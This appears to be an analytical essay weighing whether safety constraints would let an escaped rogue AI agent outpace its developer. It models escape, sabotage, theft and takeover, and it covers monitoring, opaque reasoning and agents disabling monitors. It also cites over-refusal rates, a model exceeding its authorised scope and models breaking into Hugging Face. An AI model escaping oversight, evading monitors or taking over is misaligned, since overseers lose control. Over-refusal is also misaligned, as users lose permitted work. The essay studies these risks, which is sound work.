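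*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes how the process would work. The safety case covers the model's training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and each can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically. A discovery that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every run it affects.

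In Drexler's terms, this is participation. People must write, criticise and approve a document before the run can proceed, which is well beyond the "minimal" oversight he expected basic research to need. The veto could also matter a good deal. If three leaders each independently blocked 5 per cent of runs, they would together block about 14 per cent. In practice they would see the same evidence and often object to the same runs, so the total would be lower at the same individual rates.

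Writing a safety case may delay a training run by much less time than the document takes to write, because a team can do most of the writing while it prepares the run. If the document takes ten days and eight of them overlap with other preparations, the run starts only two days late. The guidelines concern reinforcement learning on frontier models, and a lab can do many smaller experiments between those runs. Drexler's fast inner loop could continue in those experiments while people decided when to apply the results at full scale.

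By November OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before it could be released to the public. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases". A delay in public release need not slow research, because the company can use a model internally before customers get it. A delay in internal release matters more, because recursive improvement depends on using each new model to develop the next, and the older model has to do the research until the new one is approved. A rogue agent could put a successor to work as soon as its training ended.

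### Oversight and help

People also take part in AI research for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Without that help, the agents would presumably have failed at many of those tasks. The time people spent helping was not an alignment tax, and a rogue agent would have to work without their help.

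A simple comparison shows when help is worth waiting for. Let an attempt at a task take an agent T hours, and let w be the extra hours it spends waiting for a person. Its chance of success is p₀ alone and p₁ with help. Working alone, it produces p₀/T successes an hour. With help it produces p₁/(T + w). Help speeds up the research when

p₁/p₀ > 1 + w/T.

If more than half of the successes really depended on a person, then p₁ is more than twice p₀, and help is worthwhile as long as the agent waits no longer than it works. For a six-hour task, it could wait up to six hours. This comparison understates the value of help because a developer can give the computers another task while one agent waits. But it also ignores what the person could have done with the time, and some agents may have been able to reach the same result without help, only more slowly.

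The same person often provides both help and oversight. An engineer who reads AI-written code before it goes into a training system may find an ordinary bug or discover that the agent has quietly disabled a monitor. A rogue agent that skips this review saves the engineer's time but leaves the bugs in the code. While agents still make many mistakes that people can catch, skipping review could easily do the agent more harm than good.

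Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, go further and argue that keeping people involved in AI research is the faster way to advanced AI as well as the safer one. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they propose "co-improvement", in which developers build AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing a problem to analysing errors.

They argue in part that people and AI systems are currently good at different things, so a team can do what neither could do alone. They also point out that AI systems tend to get better at the skills developers target. Developers have put much more effort into coding than into research collaboration, so new benchmarks and training data for collaboration might bring gains they are missing.

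The other part of the case is that improving people's ability to do research should bring the next large change of method sooner. Weston and Foerster cite two earlier changes. The first combined ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with the neural network AlexNet, and the second combined web text with transformers, the design behind current language models. Both needed new data and new methods together, and both came after people had done a lot of work and followed many false leads. People can also notice when an automated system is pursuing a badly chosen goal, which it might otherwise pursue very efficiently for months.

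Their position paper doesn't measure whether mixed teams make faster progress than AI systems alone. The historical examples can't show this either, because no AI system could do the research at the time. But they do make it plausible that people still contribute something on the hardest and least defined problems, where agents have had the least practice. OpenAI's figures on human intervention suggest that people were still useful on far more routine work nine months after the paper appeared.

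This may not last. Weston and Foerster expect AI to surpass people at every task in the long run, and they base their claim about speed partly on AI not yet being mature enough to improve itself fully. In Gwern's account of advanced chess, human partners at first chose the moves but eventually became the cause of losses. If AI research goes the same way, the engineer reading the agents' code will eventually find no bugs that another program would have missed. She may still have to read it in case an agent has disabled a monitor, and the whole delay will then be an alignment tax.

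## How much do capability limits and restricted methods cost?

Human review slows a developer down, while other safety rules limit the capabilities it can build or release. These rules may keep a model from customers, leave something out of its training or forbid a method that might have improved it. Whether a rogue agent could gain by dropping such a rule depends mostly on whether the developer has already built the capability in question.

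### Limits on release and limits on development

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking capability. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full capability. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

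Both decisions probably cost OpenAI sales, but both models still exist. OpenAI can use Astra's hacking ability to test its own security, for example, whatever it lets customers do. A limit on release keeps a capability from the public but leaves it inside the pipeline, so an agent that ignored the limit could do only what its former developer already could. The agent would have something the pipeline lacks only if it built a capability that a limit on development had kept everyone else from building.

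In an intermediate case, a developer might train a model but withhold it from its own researchers as well as from customers. If OpenAI decided that GPT-6.1 Astra was too unreliable for internal work, its research would continue with an older model, and a rogue copy of GPT-6.1 would be better than the model its researchers were using. But OpenAI could reverse that decision in a day if it had to, whereas a capability it had never built might take months to develop.

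Lost sales can also slow research, since a company with less revenue can buy fewer computers. This helps a rogue agent only by making its competitor smaller, because the agent doesn't get the lost revenue.

### What safety training costs

Most published measurements concern safety training, in which a developer trains a capable model to refuse harmful requests and may make it less capable at other tasks. Researchers have most closely studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

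Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 safety examples from each of two datasets, in separate runs. DirectRefusal pairs harmful requests with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain's examples contain long reasoning. Training on DirectRefusal cut the model's average score on three mathematics and science tests from 63.40 per cent to 32.49 per cent, and its rate of harmful answers from 60.4 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Training on SafeChain cut the average score to 56.31 per cent and the rate of harmful answers to 30.8 per cent.

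Ten minutes of DirectRefusal safety training on eight processors erased all the model's gains from reasoning training and left its average below the 40.76 it had scored before it learned to reason at length. The 7-point loss from SafeChain is less certain than it looks, because almost half of it comes from three fewer correct answers on AIME24, a mathematics competition with 30 questions.

Safety training also didn't always make models safer. A second model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, after SafeChain training, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly. A third, DeepSeek32B, lost only 1 point. SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues guessed that training does less damage when the examples resemble what the model would have written itself.

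Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this guess on the smaller s1.1-7B. They had the model reword each safety example, then trained it on the reworded set. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered reasoning accuracy by 39 points, and rewording recovered 30 of them. With another dataset, STAR-1, rewording recovered only about 3 of the 17 points lost. Unfamiliar wording therefore explains much of the loss with DirectRefusal but little of it with STAR-1.

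Another possible cause is that ordinary training changes more of the model than it needs to. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, froze the original model and trained only a small correction to it, using a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A neural network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. If W is one of these tables, with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces it with

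W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the size of the correction. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the correction can change W. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained the whole model, the changes typically had an effective rank of 40 to 100. With LoRA, a rank of 1 was enough to make the model about as safe, and reasoning stayed close to its original level on models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion model even improved, while the larger ones slipped a little on some tests.

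The proposed explanation is that refusing is a simple skill and reasoning a complicated one, so a narrow correction like LoRA can add the first without disturbing much of the second. If so, LoRA should protect simpler abilities less well. In a test on a model whose main ability was following instructions, LoRA no longer avoided the trade-off between safety and ability.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) report results in *ThinkSafe* that fit this account. They used LoRA for every method they compared on the Qwen3 family, including DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal then lowered reasoning scores by 4.3 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.9 at 1.7 billion and 0.2 at 4 billion, compared with the earlier drop of 31 points for s1.1-32B. The models and tests differ, so LoRA may not explain the whole difference. In their own method, ThinkSafe, they tell a model that a request is harmful, have it write a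 refusal, and train it on the refusals that a separate safety checker accepts. This lowered reasoning scores by a point or less on the two smallest models.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, dealt with the conflict inside the training process. At each step, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters. Let g_s be the gradient for safety and g_r the gradient for reasoning. If their inner product g_s·g_r is negative, a step towards safety is also a step away from good reasoning. SAVeR² then removes the part of g_s that opposes g_r:

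g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s·g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r.

The remaining safety gradient no longer harms reasoning, at least for a very small step. Real training steps are larger, so they can still do some damage.

| Experiment | Model | Safety training | Reasoning average before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.40 | 32.49 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.40 | 56.31 |
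| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, rewritten | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | ThinkSafe | 44.95 | 43.97 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | ThinkSafe | 64.87 | 64.39 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SAVeR² | 45.94 | 47.39 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAVeR² | 65.50 | 64.82 |
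| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SAVeR² | 73.35 | 73.84 |

The teams used different tests, so only the change within each row means much. The averages can also hide differences between tests. With SAVeR², the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.76 to 33.73 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test that is probably the closest of Sun and colleagues' tests to AI research. The 14-billion-parameter model gained a point on it. Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, but the only test of general ability they compare there is MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The model's score on it fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

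Where scores rose, safety training may not be the reason. SAVeR² mixes mathematics and programming problems into its safety training, so its two gains might come from those problems. Among the methods that Lee and colleagues compared on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SafePath raised the reasoning average from 74.47 to 75.85 but barely changed the model's safety. STAR-1 made the model somewhat safer and barely changed the average, which is better evidence that a developer can sometimes make a model safer without reducing its capability.

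*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, and reports that a slight loss remained even after researchers had reduced it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, argues that the trade-off depends on how researchers train and test a model, and that they should measure it each time instead of assuming a loss. The newer experiments favour the later survey. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that starts earlier, adding synthetic documents to a model's initial training data to improve its later behaviour. This appeared to have a marginal effect on general capability.

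A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones, which these reasoning scores don't measure. After SAVeR² training, a model refused 22 per cent of harmless prompts in tests built to provoke this mistake, compared with under 5 per cent before. Without extra training against the mistake, it refused 48 per cent. An AI researcher that declines to debug a security tool because the code looks like an attack is a real nuisance. A developer can avoid much of this by using a version without refusal training for its own research, but this carries some risk. OpenAI was running its models without their usual safeguards when the models broke into Hugging Face. A developer that does its research this way isn't held back by needless refusals, so a rogue agent gains no advantage over it by being free of them.

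### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering training data limits development itself. The developer removes text about a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns that subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first searched each document for suspicious terms. About 92 per cent of the main training set passed this search, which took almost no computing, and a small classifier checked the rest. The classifier used 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model did. The models trained on filtered data had much less knowledge of the dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

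Filtering training data adds far less overhead than OpenAI's monitoring, which adds roughly 20 per cent, because a filter processes each document only once, before training, while a monitor must run for as long as the model does.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens (words and fragments of words) from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable decline in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, so filtering might work at least as well on larger models.

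The factor of 7,000 applies to medical knowledge, so ignoring the filter would speed up an agent's AI research only if that research needed medicine. The agent could also get some of the missing knowledge with less effort than training a new model would take. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous facts when given the relevant text, so an agent with internet access could look things up. Training the knowledge into the model is harder. The filtered models resisted further training on 300 million tokens of the forbidden biology, which took about 17 hours on two processors, but no defence the team tried withstood that training combined with access to the text.

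Filtering does more damage to a model's useful abilities when the forbidden subject is close to a useful one. Rathi and Radford found that a filter that removes more medicine also tends to do more damage to biology, though filtering by token reduces this trade-off. Neither experiment covered a subject as close to AI research as hacking is to programming. A model that had never seen an exploit might be worse at finding ordinary bugs, and an agent could recover the ability that the pipeline lost. A filter that removed machine learning itself would be the extreme case, but a developer that wants its models to do AI research is very unlikely to use one.

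### Training methods that developers avoid

Developers also rule out methods that might produce better models. OpenAI says that during reinforcement learning its automated graders score only a model's actions and answers and do not see its written reasoning. If a grader punished the model for writing that it planned to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing down the plan, and the monitors that read its reasoning would miss it.

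The rule could make training less efficient. If a 20-step solution goes wrong at step 18, a grader that sees only the final answer marks the whole attempt as a failure, while one that sees the reasoning could credit the first 17 steps. Without that credit, a model may need many more attempts to learn the same lesson. How many more depends on the task, and OpenAI has not said how much the rule affects the training of its own models.

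SAVeR² rewards a model partly for how its reasoning deals with safety, which is close to what OpenAI avoids. When Sun and colleagues removed the reward for explicit safety reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower in mathematics and slightly higher in programming, while its safety scores fell considerably. This suggests that a developer that doesn't grade a model's reasoning loses some apparent safety but little capability. However, the reward concerned only safety, and grading each step of a proof or program for correctness might improve a model's research much more.

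The choice between readable and opaque reasoning may matter even more. A model that reasons in words has to turn its internal state into a token before it can continue. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, while the internal state might consist of 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 80,000 bits. Much of that capacity is surely redundant. But a model that passed its internal state directly from one step to the next, in a form people could not read, could in principle keep much that words leave out, such as several half-formed approaches to a problem.

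Opaque reasoning also has technical drawbacks. A developer can train a model on every token of a written solution at once, because the text already exists. Nobody has a library of opaque reasoning to train on, and a model would have to compute each internal state before starting on the next, which makes training slower. So developers might prefer reasoning in words for now even if they had no interest in safety. There seems to be no public measurement of whether a frontier model would gain from opaque reasoning, or by how much. The largest possible gain to an agent is therefore also the least certain estimate in the objection to Drexler.

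Drexler expected deep learning to stay opaque, so he proposed constraints that work from outside the system and did not ask for readable reasoning. He also suggested training other networks to detect what an opaque representation contains, but excluded representations that are "adversarially opaque", meaning that something has arranged them to resist detection. Developers who insist on readable reasoning therefore accept a constraint that his model does not include.

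### Is AI research a bounded task?

If Drexler is right that optimising a system for a bounded task removes only what the task doesn't need, a developer loses nothing by keeping AI systems focused on their tasks.

The filtering experiments support part of this argument. Rathi and Radford's model lost nearly all of its medical knowledge and was no worse at unrelated subjects, so a developer seems able to remove knowledge that a task doesn't require without harming performance on the task. But the argument covers only constraints that remove something useless. Engineers optimising a race car will leave out the passenger seats, but they will also leave out a speed limiter unless the rules of the race require one. If opaque reasoning turns out to work better, a ban on it would limit performance, as a speed limiter does.

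Drexler's argument also depends on the task being bounded. He requires that the objective have limits in space, time and scope, and that the scoring count both the resources used and any unintended effects on people. Plenty of AI research meets these conditions. For example, a developer might ask a system to make a training program run faster on eight given processors by Friday without changing the program's results. That task doesn't reward the system for acquiring more processors or planning beyond the deadline.

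A research programme is harder to fit into the conditions because it has no natural end and nobody knows in advance which knowledge will prove useful. Drexler himself argues that broad knowledge of the world can improve even a task as bounded as translation. Time limits also discourage work whose benefits come later. If people judge a system on each week's results, it has little reason to spend two weeks writing a debugging tool that would then save an hour a day.

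Drexler could reply that a developer can make building the tool a separate task with its own deadline, and that a research programme is a long series of such tasks. I think most researchers would agree that research works this way. But somebody has to think of the tool and decide to spend two weeks on it. If people make those choices, each task stays bounded and the research moves only as fast as they decide. If an AI system makes them, it is pursuing an open-ended goal, and the argument that optimisation will keep it narrow no longer applies. Task focus therefore brings little disadvantage within a single job, but it is unproven whether the same is true for a whole research programme.

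### From test scores to research speed

These experiments measured how many questions a model answered correctly. They did not time any research, so a lower score could correspond to a large loss of research speed or to none.

Small losses in reliability can add up over a long job. If a job takes 100 steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and a single failure ruins everything, the job succeeds about 37 per cent of the time. If safety training lowers the success rate of each step to 98.5 per cent, the job succeeds about 22 per cent of the time, a loss of two fifths of the successful jobs. Real agents can often notice a failed step and repeat it, losing a little time instead of the whole job. A test made of short, separate questions can't show whether a failed step would ruin a job or only delay it.

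Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, ran an experiment a little closer to research that builds on itself. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempt 189 tasks and try to improve its results for up to 20 rounds, while a monitor stopped any task on which the model drifted too far from its original goal. Quality rose by 18.3 per cent in programming and 16.8 per cent in mathematics, but by only 3.8 per cent in truthfulness. Early improvements brought little drift. The drift per improvement had risen by the second or third round, then levelled off.

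If that pattern held for AI research, safety limits would restrict improvement more as it went on, and an agent without them would benefit most in the later rounds. But the evidence is weak. Sahoo and colleagues compare each task with its own starting point, not with a run without safeguards, so their results don't measure how much improvement the safeguards prevented. They also report conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable result, 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another.

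Direct evidence about speed has a similar gap, since it doesn't show how fast research would have gone without safety rules. Anthropic had such rules in force during the acceleration that METR estimated there. They did not prevent the acceleration, but without them it might have been somewhat greater, or no different. Much of AI research consists of waiting for experiments to run. If a model that scores a point lower in mathematics because of safety training chooses the same week-long training run as a model without that loss, both wait a week for the result.

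## How large must the cost be before a rogue agent pulls ahead?

We can work out how much safety rules would have to slow a developer's research for its escaped agent to overtake it, even if we don't know how much they actually slow it. Xu and Shulman made an early attempt in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (2021). They thought the developer's greater resources would be very hard to overcome, but also that the agent's intellectual property would make it much wealthier than the money it held would suggest.

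### An employee against a hedge fund

In Xu and Shulman's example, a company named Alpha spends a trillion dollars to create an AI system, Alice. Alice copies itself onto the internet, has no alignment tax from then on, and so outcompetes Alpha and takes over the world. They called this story naive. Alpha would start with between 100 and 1,000,000 times Alice's resources, so its alignment tax would have to be very large for Alice to end up with much of the world, even if Alice's resources grew faster.

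They compared Alice to an employee who goes rogue from a trillion-dollar hedge fund. The employee has $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. They wrote that even if unethical methods doubled her yearly growth rate relative to the fund's, she would need 13 years to catch up.

That is correct if the fund's lead halves every year. She then needs n years, where 2ⁿ = 10,000, and n is about 13.3. On the same assumption, a hundredfold lead would last 6.6 years and a millionfold lead about 20. But twice the growth rate could also mean that she earns 10 per cent a year while the fund earns 5. A commenter called Hoagy pointed out that catching up would then take 189 years, which is ln(10,000)/ln(1.05). Even that is slightly too short, because the employee gains on the fund by a factor of 1.10/1.05 a year, or about 4.8 per cent. The exact answer is

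ln(10,000) / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 198 years.

For the lead to halve in a year, the fund would have to double its money, say, while the employee quadrupled hers.

These figures assume that the employee gets richer only by reinvesting. Hoagy noted that investors could also move their money to her, and he could very easily imagine swings much faster than yearly doublings. He mentioned the asset manager BlackRock and suggested studying how large passive funds came to manage trillions of dollars with, as he understood it, only small pricing advantages. A rogue agent would get the same kind of help if a company or government let it use their computers.

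Xu and Shulman mainly argue that the employee starts with more than $100 million. Much of a hedge fund's value lies in its trading strategies, so an employee who knows them may leave with closer to 10 per cent of the fund's wealth than 0.01 per cent. The argument applies even more strongly to Alice, because Alice itself is the valuable property. Alice consists of weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, and could sell a copy of them to Beta, a company that wants to enter Alpha's market.

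To estimate what Beta would pay, Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on the model is worth one to three times its trillion-dollar training cost, that competition between Alpha and Beta halves the profits, and that Beta expects 10 to 50 per cent of the market. The lowest value is then $1 trillion × ½ × 10%, or $50 billion, which matches their figure. The highest is $3 trillion × ½ × 50%, or $750 billion, but they give $1.5 trillion, which is the result without the halving.

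Even $750 billion may be too high. Ben Pace, another commenter, thought a second seller could cut profits by much more than half, since the two could undercut each other until the price reached the cost of production. Xu replied that he wasn't sure how this works in practice, but in theory perfect competition would push the price down to the cost of supplying one more customer, which is very low for software.

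The amounts are so large because Xu and Shulman expect investors to see powerful AI coming. They borrow Paul Christiano's argument that if someone can raise money to train a system that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to spend half as much six months earlier on a system that would only transform it. Investors would therefore keep spending more until a training run returned perhaps three times its cost, rather than thirty. The market for such models would then be a moderate fraction of the world's wealth, and the weights would be worth a substantial part of that market.

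If Alice could spend all the proceeds on computers, it would have between 5 and 75 per cent of the computers Alpha could buy with a trillion dollars. At 5 per cent, Alice would still be far behind in research, but at 75 per cent it might already be ahead.

### The break-even point

Growth economists have a formula for how research input turns into better technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a version from the economist Charles Jones to AI. In its usual form,

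growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β).

Here A is the level of technology and L is the amount of research input. The exponent λ determines how much extra input helps, and β determines how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same formula, multiplied by a constant for overall research productivity.

The formula can also describe a race between a developer and a rogue agent. The model below is only an illustration with round numbers, and neither work uses the formula in this way. Let the sanctioned pipeline have one unit of research resources and lose a share t of them to safety constraints. The agent has resources equal to a share s of the pipeline's and loses nothing. Because the agent has just left the pipeline, both start from the same technology, so the A terms cancel. With p written for λ,

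agent's speed / pipeline's speed = (s / (1 − t))^p.

The agent is faster only if s is greater than 1 − t. The tax must exceed 10 per cent if the agent has 90 per cent of the pipeline's resources, 50 per cent if it has half, and 99 per cent if it has 1 per cent. At the far end of Xu and Shulman's range, the tax must exceed 99.9999 per cent. These thresholds do not depend on p.

If monitors took a tenth of OpenAI's research computing, as in the earlier estimate, a rogue agent whose only advantage was doing without them would need more than 90 per cent of OpenAI's resources to do research faster than the company.

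Below the break-even point, p determines how far behind the agent is. If p is 1, twice the input brings twice the progress. It is usually lower because extra researchers may duplicate each other's efforts or struggle to do the most valuable work in parallel (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Estimates vary widely. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) found an average of about 0.2 across earlier studies, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes 0.75.

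If p = 0.5 and the pipeline is subject to a 30 per cent tax, an agent with 1 per cent of the pipeline's resources has a relative speed of the square root of 0.01/0.7, or about 12 per cent. Without the tax, it would be 10 per cent. A developer would certainly notice losing 30 per cent of its research input, but the loss raises the small agent's relative speed by only two percentage points. With the same tax, Alice would have about 27 per cent of Alpha's speed if its weights sold for $50 billion, and would be about 4 per cent faster than Alpha if they sold for $750 billion.

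The agent's share can also change. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the pipeline's computing grows at that rate, the agent has to expand 3.3-fold a year just to keep its share, and 6.6-fold to double it. If the agent doubles its share every year, the pipeline's lead halves each year, as in the hedge-fund example. Starting from 1 per cent, the agent would match an untaxed pipeline in about 6.6 years and break even with one under a 30 per cent tax in about 6.1, so the tax brings the crossing forward by only about six months.

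### Delays, ceilings and excluded methods

A delay can cost more than the same proportional loss of computers. If p is below 1, a developer that loses half its computers loses less than half its progress, because the remaining computers can take over the most useful experiments. If all its research stops for half the year, it loses half its progress. Let f be the fraction of the time lost, with no other tax. The agent is then faster if

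s > (1 − f)^(1/p).

Suppose, as an extreme case, that pauses as frequent as OpenAI's in the summer of 2026 stopped all research for a third of the time. With p at 0.5, the agent would break even with 44 per cent of the pipeline's resources, compared with 67 per cent if the developer lost a third of its computers instead. An agent with 1 per cent of the resources would break even only if the pipeline were idle 90 per cent of the time.

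A single pause matters much less. During a two-week pause, an agent with 1 per cent of the resources would make as much progress as an unconstrained pipeline makes in 1.4 days. The developer would make up the difference within two days of restarting.

An agent that keeps improving will eventually pass a fixed ceiling, but a small agent may need years. Suppose research with the pipeline's full resources doubles capability every four months. An agent with 1 per cent of those resources works at a tenth of the speed when p is 0.5, so it needs 40 months for each doubling. If it starts level with a pipeline that has just reached its ceiling, it will be twice as capable as the pipeline after 40 months. The developer could then lift the ceiling, and even with a 30 per cent tax the pipeline would catch up in about five and a half months. A ceiling is therefore most dangerous if the developer doesn't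 know about the agent, or if the agent can use its lead to do serious harm before the pipeline catches up.

An excluded method has to make up for the difference in resources by itself. If it multiplies the agent's research speed by m, the agent breaks even when

m = ((1 − t) / s)^p.

If a rogue agent has 1 per cent of the pipeline's resources and the pipeline bears no other tax, the method must speed up research tenfold for the agent to match the pipeline's speed. A 30 per cent tax lowers the requirement only to 8.4-fold. A method that doubled research speed would be a major discovery, but without that tax the agent would work at a fifth of the pipeline's speed.

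Some methods might instead make each advance bring the next one sooner, but a small agent would need an extraordinary method of this kind to win within a few years. Suppose each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, while the pipeline's progress stays steady. The agent's first doubling takes 40 months, the second 36, the third 32.4, and so on. If the pattern could continue forever, the agent would overtake the pipeline after about 33 years. If each doubling took half as long as the last, it would need less than seven years.

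Ordinary-sized alignment taxes matter when the agent and the pipeline have about equal resources, as they might if a rival company or a government ran the agent in its own data centres. With equal resources, a 30 per cent tax, p at 0.5 and a four-month doubling time, the agent achieves 3 doublings in a year and the pipeline about 2.5. The agent leads by a factor of about 1.4 after one year and about 2 after two years.

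| Result | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's speed relative to the pipeline, with s = 1% and t = 30% | 43% | 12% | 1.4% |
| Share of time the pipeline must lose for an agent with s = 1% to break even | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| Time an agent with s = 1% takes to double its capability | 10 months | 40 months | 400 months |
| Speed-up an excluded method must bring, with s = 1% and t = 0 | 2.5-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
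| Agent's lead after a year, with s = 100% and t = 30% | 1.15 times | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |

A small agent does best when p is low, because the pipeline's extra computers then add little. At p = 0.2, an excluded method that speeds up research two and a half times would be enough for the agent to pull ahead, and a ceiling would give it a large lead within a couple of years. At p = 1, the agent with 1 per cent of the resources needs 33 years to double its capability, which makes it nearly harmless as a competitor. A large agent benefits more from the tax when p is high, because each computer the developer gives up to safety would have produced more research.

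### If progress speeds up or slows down

These results assume that capability doubles at a steady rate while resources stay the same. In a fully automated pipeline, that requires a balance between two effects. Better technology produces better AI researchers, which raises L, but it also uses up the easier ideas. If research labour is proportional to A multiplied by the number of computers K, the growth formula becomes

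growth rate of A = K^λ × A^(λ−β).

When λ equals β, the A term disappears and growth stays constant. When λ is larger than β, each advance makes the next one quicker. Chan and colleagues measure this balance with r, the returns to research effort, which is λ/β in this notation. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else held research back, full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about 18 months.

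The present feedback looks weaker. Cunningham and colleagues find in their calibration that progress would speed up without growth in outside inputs if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at around 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, though they say the data are poor and the gain has been rising.

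Acceleration would not move the initial break-even point, because both sides start with the same technology, but it would change how the gap develops. Suppose each doubling takes a tenth less time than the last for both sides, with p at 0.5 and a 30 per cent tax. An agent with equal resources would be about 1.6 times as capable as the pipeline after one year and 4.2 times after two, compared with 1.4 and 2 times if progress were steady. But an agent with 1 per cent of the resources would fall further behind. After two years the pipeline would be about 65 times as capable as the agent, compared with about 21 times under steady progress.

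Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues similarly that when the growth of national economies accelerates, an initial lead keeps widening. Faster progress therefore makes a safety tax more dangerous if the rogue agent has roughly as many computers as the developer, and less dangerous if it has very few.

If each doubling instead took a tenth longer than the last, the equal agent would lead by a factor of about 1.3 after a year. Its lead would keep growing but never exceed about 3.7, because each improvement would be harder for the agent than for the pipeline behind it.

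### Are resources the right measure?

Donald Hobson, commenting on Xu and Shulman's post, rejected the comparison of resources altogether. He thought it assumed that an agent has a well-defined quantity of resources, can increase them only slowly by reinvesting, and can survive sabotage by anyone with far fewer, which he called "blatantly untrue". An AI system, he argued, could steal a company's money or divert it while the company still appeared to control it. It might also take over the world by being the first to develop a technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, that required only an insight and ordinary laboratory equipment. Nuclear weapons wouldn't protect a country from an AI that could get the country's commanders to aim them where it wanted by sending one carefully written message.

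The model can roughly account for sabotage and theft. Suppose again that the agent has 1 per cent of the resources and the pipeline's tax is 30 per cent. To break even by sabotage alone, the agent would have to destroy about 98.6 per cent of the pipeline's resources. It would need to steal only about 41 per cent of them, because theft adds to the agent's resources as well as reducing the pipeline's. That is still an enormous theft, and a developer that noticed it would presumably try to shut the machines down.

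Hobson's single insight is harder to account for, because being first then matters more than being faster, and a slower researcher is sometimes first by luck. Suppose each side's chance of finding the decisive insight on a given day is proportional to its research speed. With p at 0.5, the agent with 1 per cent of the resources has a speed of 0.1 and the taxed pipeline a speed of about 0.84, so the agent's chance of being first is 0.1/0.94, or about 11 per cent. The chance is about 30 per cent if p is 0.2, and 1.4 per cent if p is 1. An 11 per cent chance of losing control of the world would be intolerable. However, most of that risk comes from the agent's existence and not from the safety constraints, because the chance would still be about 9 per cent without the tax.

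Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, agreed with Hobson. He compared Alice to Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso, three conquistadors who conquered far larger populations within a generation of each other. He chose three because one could have been lucky. He thought Alice's advantages over Alpha might be at least as great as theirs over the people they conquered. The comparison shows that the number of soldiers can be a poor guide to who will win. But Cortés had large armies of Indigenous allies as well as his own few hundred men, and in the model those allies raised his s.

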